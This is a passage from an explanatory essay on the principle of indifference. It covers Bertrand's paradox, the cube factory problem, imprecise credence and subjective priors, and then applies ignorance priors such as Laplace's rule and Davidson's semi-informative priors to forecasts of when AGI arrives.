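This average comes from a legitimate prior, a mixture of the three distributions, and the prior gives the same answer whether we ask about edge, area or volume. But the average depends on which quantities we include. A cube's moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to set spinning, is proportional to the fifth power of its edge. A uniform prior on it gives 1/32, and including it lowers the average to 0.23. The cube's diagonal is proportional to its edge and gives 1/2, so adding the diagonal to the original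 three raises the average to 0.34. If we average over the first n powers of the edge, we get (1 − 2^(−n))/n, which approaches 0 as n grows. If we average over the first n roots instead, the result approaches 1.

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox*, averaged over all possible distributions instead of over a short list. They divided the random chord problem in two. The "easy" problem is to specify what someone throws: a stick, two pebbles that land on the circumference, or one pebble that marks the chord's midpoint. The "hard" problem is to say what "at random" means once that is specified. To solve it, they applied indifference to the ways of throwing the object instead of to the places where it might land.

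For a stick tossed onto a circle of radius 1, let x be the stick's distance from one side of the circle, measured at right angles to the stick. x ranges from 0 to 2, and the chord is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle when x is between 1/2 and 3/2. Each way of tossing the stick corresponds to a probability density for x, and the probability of a long chord can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the density. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi divided the range into n equal cells. For each nonempty set of cells, they took the density that spreads the probability evenly over that set, which gives 2^n − 1 densities. They then averaged these densities with equal weight and let n go to infinity.

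With two cells, for example, there are three densities. One puts all the probability in the left cell, another puts it all in the right cell, and the third divides it equally. The left cell's average probability is (1 + 0 + 1/2)/3 = 1/2, and the right cell's is the same. The average is uniform for any number of cells. This "universal average" gives 1/2 for the stick, 1/3 for the two pebbles and 1/4 for the single pebble.

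We can do the same with the cubes. If we divide the range of edges into two cells of 1 cm, the average probability of an edge of at most 1 cm is 1/2. If we divide the range of volumes into eight cells of 1 cm³, there are 255 densities, and each cell's average probability is 1/8, including the first cell, which contains the cubes with edges of at most 1 cm. Averaging over all distributions therefore gives van Fraassen's conflicting answers again.

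Shackel (2024), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, criticised the universal average at length, and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, summarises and answers his objections. Shackel's most serious charge is that the method leads to a regress. Averaging over distributions requires weighting them, which amounts to putting a probability distribution over probability distributions. There are infinitely many possible weightings, none is uniquely uniform, and different choices give different answers. If we try to be indifferent between the weightings, the same problem recurs one level higher.

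Sassoli de Bianchi replied in October 2026 with a proof that many different weightings have the same average. Suppose we divide the range into n cells of equal length. A weighting is indifferent if it stays the same when we cut up the distributions along the cell boundaries and rearrange the pieces. Under such a weighting, we can swap any two cells, so they all have the same average probability. These averages add up to 1, so each is 1/n. This holds however finely we divide the range, so the overall average is uniform. Shackel was right that there is no single correct weighting, but all the indifferent ones give the same average, so there is no need for a third level.

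The proof assumes that we know which cells are of equal size, and Sassoli de Bianchi also proved that averaging cannot establish this. Suppose that a distribution on the range from 0 to 2 stayed the same under every rearrangement, including those that stretch some pieces and compress others. It would have to be uniform, because it stays the same when equal cells are rearranged. But if we compress the interval from 0 to 1 into the interval from 0 to 1/2, and stretch the rest to fill the gap, the interval from 0 to 1/2 then holds half of the probability, while a uniform distribution gives it only a quarter. So no distribution stays the same under every rearrangement. Sassoli de Bianchi therefore fully conceded Shackel's point that different ways of describing the chords lead to different averages.

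He argued that the measure of size comes from the physical description of the object. For sticks, essentially only one measure on the straight lines of a plane stays the same when we shift or rotate the lines, and it gives a probability of 1/2, as Jaynes's method did. Shifts and rotations don't single out a measure for the cubes, because moving or turning a cube changes neither its edge length nor its volume. The theorem answers the charge of regress but doesn't determine which measure of size to use, which is what van Fraassen's puzzle is about.

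Shackel also considered giving equal weights to Bertrand's three answers, which yields (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/3 = 13/36. Sassoli de Bianchi regards this as the correct answer to a different problem, in which someone first picks at random which kind of object to throw. Likewise, the cube factory's average, 7/24, would be correct for a cube that was equally likely to come from any of three factories, one with uniform edges, one with uniform areas and one with uniform volumes.

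In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, Gyenis and Rédei (2015) argue that the paradox shows only that relabelling the outcomes can change which distribution counts as uniform, and that this does not undermine the principle of indifference. They add that no version of the principle can guarantee accurate probabilities. According to the university's record of *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel's own solution uses a more general principle about knowledge and belief to restrict the cases to which the principle of indifference applies. If such a restriction excludes the cubes, we no longer have three conflicting answers, but we still need an account of what an ignorant person should believe.

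### Ignorance without a single prior

Perhaps someone who knows nothing about the factory should not have a definite probability at all. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, complained that people who adopt indifference principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces risk, because she knows the probabilities. Weatherson called it a "cognitive achievement" to get to where we can treat a proposition as risky. On this view, our ignorance about the factory does not entitle us to give an edge of at most 1 cm a probability of 1/2.

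Norton kept the principle of indifference but denied that belief must take the form of a probability. In an example he took from Keynes, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which, so we believe each to the same degree. We are also ignorant about whether he comes from France or the British Isles, so we believe those two to the same degree. We therefore believe "Ireland" to the same degree as "the British Isles", which includes it. This is impossible if these degrees of belief are positive probabilities, because the British Isles would have to be twice as probable as Ireland. Norton concluded that someone who knows nothing gives the same degree of belief, somewhere between certainty and complete disbelief, to every proposition that could be either true or false.

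An edge of at most 1 cm, a volume of at most 1 cm³ and an edge over 1 cm all get the same degree of belief, so van Fraassen's answers no longer conflict.

Norton had a further argument, which does not depend on merging or splitting possibilities. Suppose we know only that x is between 0 and 1. Replacing x by 1 − x turns the problem into one that looks exactly the same, and so does replacing it by 1 − √(2x − x²). In both cases, making the same replacement again restores the original number. If our probabilities for x must be the same after each change, we get a contradiction:

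1. The first change turns numbers above 0.5 into numbers below 0.5, so the probability of a number below 0.5 must equal that of a number above 0.5.
2. The second change turns numbers above 0.5 into numbers below about 0.134, so the probability of a number below 0.134 must also equal that of a number above 0.5.
3. The interval from 0.134 to 0.5 must therefore have no probability.

We can show in the same way, starting from other numbers, that every point between 0 and 1 has an interval around it with zero probability, which leaves no probability anywhere. So no probability distribution can satisfy all the symmetries of complete ignorance.

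One drawback of Norton's view is that an ignorant person believes equally strongly that the edge is at most 1 cm and that it is at most 1.99 cm. His framework requires only that we never believe a proposition less than one that entails it. Someone offered the same prize for a correct bet on either proposition should still choose 1.99 cm, since that bet wins whenever the other does, but their degrees of belief don't reflect this. The ignorant person also needs a new rule for learning, because Bayes' theorem works with probabilities and so can't determine how this degree of belief should change once we start to measure cubes.

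The philosopher James Joyce has defended imprecise credence, which represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions. The person is committed to whatever all the distributions agree on. Every distribution makes an edge of at most 1.99 cm at least as probable as an edge of at most 1 cm, so this approach preserves the comparison that Norton's loses.

If the set contains the uniform priors on edge, area and volume and all their mixtures, the probability of an edge of at most 1 cm ranges from 1/8 to 1/2. But this range again depends on the list of quantities, and including the moment of inertia would extend it down to 1/32. Joyce holds that the set should contain every distribution that the evidence does not rule out. In van Fraassen's story the evidence rules out almost nothing, so the probability ranges from 0 to 1.

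A set this wide may never learn from data. Suppose that an unknown proportion of the factory's cubes have edges of at most 1 cm, and that we measure 100 cubes and find 60 of these small ones. Many priors for the proportion work as if we had already seen a small cubes and b larger ones, where a and b are positive but need not be whole numbers. The probability that the next cube is small is then

(60 + a)/(100 + a + b).

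Setting a = b = 1 gives Laplace's uniform prior. If the set includes every positive a and b, the interval for the next cube covers everything between 0 and 1 before we measure any cubes. It still does afterwards, because however many cubes we measure, some priors in the set have a or b large enough to outweigh the data.

If we restrict the set to priors with a + b = 2, the interval for the next cube still covers everything between 0 and 1 at first, but after 100 cubes it runs only from 0.588 to 0.608. An imprecise credence can therefore express complete ignorance about the next cube and still respond to evidence. But this requires limiting how strongly the priors resist evidence, and our ignorance of the factory gives us no basis for choosing that limit. Huemer similarly argued that if initial probabilities are completely indeterminate, no evidence can make them determinate, but if they lie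 within limited ranges, evidence will typically narrow those ranges, given some further assumptions.

### Letting people choose

Subjective Bayesians let each person have a single, precise prior, but deny that ignorance determines which one it should be. One person may assign a probability of 1/2 in the cube case, another 1/4 and a third 1/8, and none of them is irrational as long as their own probabilities are consistent. This differs from imprecise credence, which attributes many distributions to one person.

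Moderate subjective Bayesians accept the Principal Principle, which says roughly that if we know an event's objective chance, our degree of belief should match it. James Hawthorne and three colleagues argued that this principle implies a version of the principle of indifference, which would make the moderate position collapse. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) rejects their argument because one of the two conditions it relies on is false. A person can consistently let known chances guide their beliefs without being indifferent when the chances are unknown.

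Subjective Bayesians can also point out that evidence often brings people's probabilities closer together. Suppose three people begin with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 that a cube is small, and each has a beta prior with a + b = 2. After 60 small cubes in 100, their probabilities that the next one is small are 0.598, 0.593 and 0.591. But a fourth person, who treats every cube as an independent toss of a fair coin, is equally consistent and will stay at 1/2 whatever the data. Huemer pointed out that the theorems used to show convergence exclude such priors by assumption. For any finite amount of data and any margin short of 1, some pair of priors that the theorems allow will still disagree by that much.

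Schwarz's objection to giving up indifference is simpler. Suppose we know only that the gardener, the butler or the cook committed a murder. Someone who is confident that the gardener did it seems to be making a mistake, but a subjective Bayesian who requires only consistency and respect for known chances cannot say what the mistake is.

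## Ignorance priors in forecasts of when AGI arrives

Forecasters sometimes have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they may be tempted to start with a prior meant to express ignorance. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Most people date the field of AI to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, and AGI has been one of the field's central aims ever since. If we set aside everything else we know about AI, we know only how much effort there has been so far and that it has not yet produced AGI.

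### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, if we know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and puts a uniform prior on that chance. For AGI, we can treat each year as a trial. After n failures, the chance that the next year also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Multiplying the chances of failure for m years in a row gives

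(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After n years without AGI, the chance of AGI within the next m years is therefore 1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With 70 years without AGI since 1956, the chance for the next ten years is 1 − 71/81, or about 12 per cent.

The chance that AGI arrives in the next year is 1/72 with the uniform prior, 1/142 with the Jeffreys prior and 0 with the Haldane prior. Over ten years, the Jeffreys prior gives 6.4 per cent, about half the figure from the uniform prior. Anyone who had used the Haldane prior would have been certain after the first year without AGI that it would never arrive.

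One argument for the uniform prior is that it maximises entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. But *Rethinking Laplace's rule of succession* includes the objection that the usual formula for entropy assumes we should describe the chance as a probability rather than as odds or the logarithm of odds. A uniform prior on the logarithm of the odds is the Haldane prior, so whether we get 12 per cent or 0 depends on which parameter we give a uniform prior.

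### Changing what counts as a trial

The choice of one year as the length of a trial is also arbitrary. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) calculates the chance of AGI within ten years that Laplace's rule would have given in 1956. The chance is 83 per cent with two-year trials, 91 per cent with one-year trials and 99 per cent with one-month trials. The rule gives the first trial a 50 per cent chance of success, however short the trial is, so shorter trials make early success more probable.

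After 70 years of failure, the length of a trial hardly affects the forecast. The chance of success in the next ten years is 11.1 per cent with ten-year trials, 12.3 per cent with one-year trials and 12.5 per cent with one-month trials.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, removed the dependence on the length of a trial altogether. They supposed that events occur at an unknown rate and required the prior on that rate to be the same in every unit of time. This is Jaynes's argument about two observers with different watches, and it again leads to the log-uniform prior. After S events in a period T, the probability of no event during a further period t is then

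(1 + t/T)^(−S).

For AGI, S is 0, and the formula gives a probability of 1 that it never arrives. As with the Haldane prior, the posterior is still improper. Requiring that units of time make no difference is therefore not enough by itself to produce a usable forecast for AGI. Sevilla and Erdil added one imaginary success, which changes the probability of no event to T/(T + t). They reached the same result by letting the trials in Laplace's rule become ever shorter, and also from a restricted form of Solomonoff induction, which favours hypotheses that short computer programs can express.

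If U is the total effort so far and V is the total by the target date, their rule gives a chance of success of 1 − U/V. When effort is measured in calendar years, V/U is 80/70 for the next ten years. We can also measure effort in researcher-years (one person working for one year). If the total number of researcher-years grows by 11 per cent a year, V/U is 2.84 after ten years. The table also shows the results for an input whose total grows tenfold, and for half an imaginary success, which corresponds to the Jeffreys prior.

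| Measure of effort | V/U after ten years | One imaginary success | Half an imaginary success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.14 | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| Researcher-years, growing 11% a year | 2.84 | 65% | 41% |
| An input that grows tenfold | 10 | 90% | 68% |

All three rows concern the same decade. The rule gives the same answer in years and in months because every year has twelve months, but a different answer in researcher-years because the number of researchers varies from year to year. We therefore can't use invariance under changes of unit to choose which quantity to measure, just as we couldn't use it to choose between the proportion of water and the ratio of wine to water.

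The choice of prior matters less when an event has happened many times. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile before 2030. With only the last three such earthquakes as data, the log-uniform prior gave 62 per cent and Laplace's rule gave 76 per cent. With the last 14, they gave 55.6 and 60.5 per cent. There is no similar record for AGI. Sevilla and Erdil warned that their rule gives poor guidance when we have good reason to expect a long wait, and they recommended using background knowledge in such cases, as Davidson does.

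### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson objected to Laplace's rule mainly because it assumes more ignorance than a sensible person would have had in 1956. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both give AGI a 50 per cent chance in the first year of work. They put the chance of success within ten years at 91 and 82 per cent respectively, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. These high early probabilities also affect later forecasts. At the end of 2020, after 64 years without success, Laplace's rule gave a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, which Davidson considered too high.

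He replaced the rule with what he called a semi-informative prior. It uses general knowledge about research projects, but no knowledge of how AI systems work or what they can do. To construct one, a forecaster makes four choices:

1. The trial definition says what counts as one chance of success, such as a calendar year.
2. The start date says when to begin counting failures. Davidson mainly used 1956.
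3. The first-trial probability says how likely the first trial was to succeed, before anyone had tried.
4. The number of "virtual successes", imaginary successes like the one that Sevilla and Erdil add, determines how quickly failures reduce the estimate. Davidson usually used one.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). Laplace's rule is the case in which N = 2 and v = 1. With one virtual success, the chance of success within the next m trials is

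m/(N − 1 + n + m).

A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore gave a chance of AGI by 2036 of 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2 per cent. The length of a trial no longer matters much, because the forecaster can choose the first-trial probability to match a fixed judgment, such as a 10 per cent chance of success in the first 20 years. Shorter trials then get a lower first-trial probability, which cancels the effect of having more of them.

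Davidson based the first-trial probability on comparisons with other kinds of project. He listed 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to develop and eventually did, with a median time of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from this list, he derived a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. He took the rarity of inventions that transform work and society to suggest a figure below 1/130. Mathematicians had solved notable conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. He called all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

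A low first-trial probability also makes failure less informative. If we start with a 20 per cent probability that AGI is impossible and otherwise follow Laplace's rule, that probability rises to 94 per cent after 64 failed years, because those failures are very unlikely under Laplace's rule. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it rises to only 23 per cent. Davidson concluded that the lack of AGI by 2020 could not by itself justify a probability much below 5 per cent of AGI by 2036. Anyone with a lower figure must either have other evidence or have expected from the beginning that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

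### Percentages instead of totals

For researchers and computation, Davidson counted each 1 per cent increase in the total as a trial. If every researcher-year were a trial, and the total grew by 11 per cent a year, the formula 1 − U/V would give AGI about a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, even after a thousand years of failure. A forecast made at the start would also put most of the probability in a period of about 20 years. Davidson thought neither result suited someone deeply unsure how hard AGI is to develop.

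He also derived the percentage rule from a standard economic model of research, in which the rate of technological progress is proportional to the number of researchers times A^φ, where A is the level of technology and φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders further progress. If φ is below 1, A is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years. With φ = 1/2, for example, A is proportional to R², so each 1 per cent increase in R raises A by 2.01 per cent. So if equal percentage increases in technology have equal chances of producing AGI, the same is true of equal percentage increases in researcher-years.

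This holds for any exponent, for the same reason that the log-uniform prior gives consistent answers about a cube's edge and volume. But it does not follow from the model that equal percentage increases in technology have equal chances. Davidson acknowledged that one could instead give equal chances to equal absolute increases.

With computation, the difference is very large. In his more cautious scenario, the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system would grow about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036. Putting these amounts directly into 1 − U/V gives a 99.95 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. We can instead measure effort in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. Computation had grown by 17.7 of these by 2020, starting from what one dollar would have bought in 1956, and would grow by another 3.3 by 2036. This gives a chance of 3.3/(17.7 + 3.3), or 16 per cent.

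To choose a first-trial probability for researcher-years, Davidson assumed that his figure for calendar years suited a field growing at 4.3 per cent a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI research had been growing at about 11 per cent, so each year contained about two and a half times as many trials as in a typical field. This raised the central estimate for 2036 from 4 to 8 per cent. For computation, he combined several methods, some of which started counting only once computers comparable to the brain became affordable. His 2021 results were:

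| Trial definition | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He then averaged over the definitions, reserved some probability for AGI being impossible, and reduced the weight of any version that implied a high probability of AGI before 2020. The resulting probability of AGI was 8 per cent by 2036, with a range from 1 to 18 per cent, and 20 per cent by 2100.

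The definition of a trial matters even more for forecasts of the distant future. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years of effort is 3 per cent if the trials are calendar years. The chance is 51 per cent if the trials are percentage increases in researcher-years, assuming that researcher-years grow by 4.3 per cent annually until 2100 and the number of researchers then stays constant.

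### Objections to the framework

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a summary of the report, calls the comparisons with other projects the report's most important part and notes that choosing different ones makes a big difference. Reviewers suggested alternatives, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, and the time between first conceiving of a technology and building it. Davidson agreed that his choices were highly subjective. The framework makes these judgments explicit but still depends on them.

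Another objection is that AGI, unlike a single draw from an urn, may require several breakthroughs, and researchers were surely less likely to finish in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years the same. His estimate rose from 4.2 per cent to 5.4 per cent with two achievements and 6.9 per cent with 100. However, this version did not specify how many achievements remained in 2020. If we knew that three independent achievements had each remained unfinished after 64 years of work, Laplace's rule would give only a 0.8 per cent chance of completing all three by 2036.

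Davidson's work made him suspicious of priors justified by simplicity, symmetry or entropy. He preferred to start from comparable cases, even weak ones. That is a reasonable response to the problem with Laplace's rule, but comparable cases do not determine what counts as a trial. Davidson gave equal weight to calendar years, researcher-years and computation, much as one might average over a cube's edge, area and volume.

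### How much computation AGI requires

A forecaster can put a prior on the amount of computation needed to train AGI, instead of counting failures, and then predict when developers will be able to afford it. Suppose the requirement is between 10^26 and 10^36 arithmetic operations. The probability that it is at most 10^35 is 10 per cent with a uniform prior and 90 per cent with a log-uniform prior. The probability that it is at most 10^31 is about 1 in 100,000 with the uniform prior and 1 in 2 with the log-uniform prior.

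Davidson used a log-uniform prior for one of his estimates. He set the lower end at 10^21 operations, roughly what a human brain might perform in two weeks, assuming that developers would have to run an AGI for at least that long to test it. He set the upper end at 10^41, an estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. He spread 80 per cent of the probability evenly over these 20 orders of magnitude, or 4 per cent each, and left 20 per cent for higher requirements.

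The largest training run in 2020, for the language model GPT-3, had used about 3 × 10^23 operations without producing AGI. Ruling out the orders of magnitude already covered raised the probability for each remaining one to about 4.5 per cent. A forecast that training runs would grow by another 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036 gave a 15 per cent probability of AGI by then, and a more aggressive forecast of 6.3 gave 28 per cent. With a prior uniform in the number of operations, rather than in its logarithm, over the same range, even the aggressive forecast would have given only about one chance in 200 billion.

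No forecaster would accept that figure, since it implies near certainty that AGI needs almost as much computation as evolution did. The log-uniform prior is much more plausible for someone who does not know the order of magnitude. Its endpoints also need justification, because repeating evolution is only one conceivable way to produce AGI, and the computation it would take is little evidence about whether a quite different method will work with a millionth as much.

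Treating the log-uniform prior as neutral is also problematic. Suppose the computation available for training grows tenfold every two years. Going from 10^26 to 10^36 operations then takes 20 years, and each year covers half an order of magnitude. A log-uniform prior over computation is therefore a uniform prior over dates, with 5 per cent of the probability in each year. A uniform prior over computation puts 90 per cent in the last two years.

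Log-uniform priors give consistent answers for computation and its square or cube, just as they do for edges and volumes. But dates depend on the logarithm of computation, which is not a power of it. A waiting time is a positive quantity with a unit, so the same reasoning could also justify a log-uniform prior on the wait. If we know that AGI is between 1 and 20 years away, that prior gives a 77 per cent chance that it arrives within ten years. A log-uniform prior on computation over the same period gives 47 per cent if computation grows exponentially, because the prior is then uniform over dates. Invariance under powers is no reason to prefer one prior to the other. If growth in computation slows down, the prior on computation gives each later year less probability.

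### When evidence matters more

Evidence reduces the importance of this choice by narrowing the range. With a uniform prior, the requirement is always equally likely to be above or below the midpoint of the range. With a log-uniform prior, the probability that it is below the midpoint is 97 per cent if the top of the range is 10^10 times the bottom, 74 per cent if it is ten times the bottom, and 58 per cent if it is twice the bottom. The choice would therefore matter little to a forecaster who knew the requirement to within a factor of two.

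The mere absence of AGI does little to narrow the range. GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 10^25 operations to train. In Davidson's log-uniform prior, ruling out requirements up to that level raises the probability for each remaining order of magnitude only from 4.5 to 4.8 per cent. GPT-4's abilities were much better evidence of how far away AGI was, but they are not part of the prior. Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his overall estimate for 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 per cent. The drop would be the same whether AI systems had stagnated or improved enormously in the meantime.

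Davidson thought his framework was less useful when we can measure how far we have come and how fast we are moving. A model from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published his report, tries to measure this. It starts from AI that can readily perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. The best guess is that training AGI would take about 10,000 times as much effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms). The model measures this gap in orders of magnitude, so a hundredfold increase covers half of it, but the same increase covers only 1 per cent if the gap is measured in operations. Ignorance gives us no reason to prefer either measure, but evidence about what each tenfold increase has achieved can help us choose.

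In 2021, Davidson wrote that AI systems were not close to matching people at tasks such as writing a novel, running a company or conducting scientific research. He considered this a reason to lower his estimate for the next few years. A forecaster in 2026 has to assess those abilities again. If AI systems have come close to matching people at such tasks, that is a reason to raise the estimate well above Davidson's 4, 8 or 15 per cent, whichever trial definition is used.
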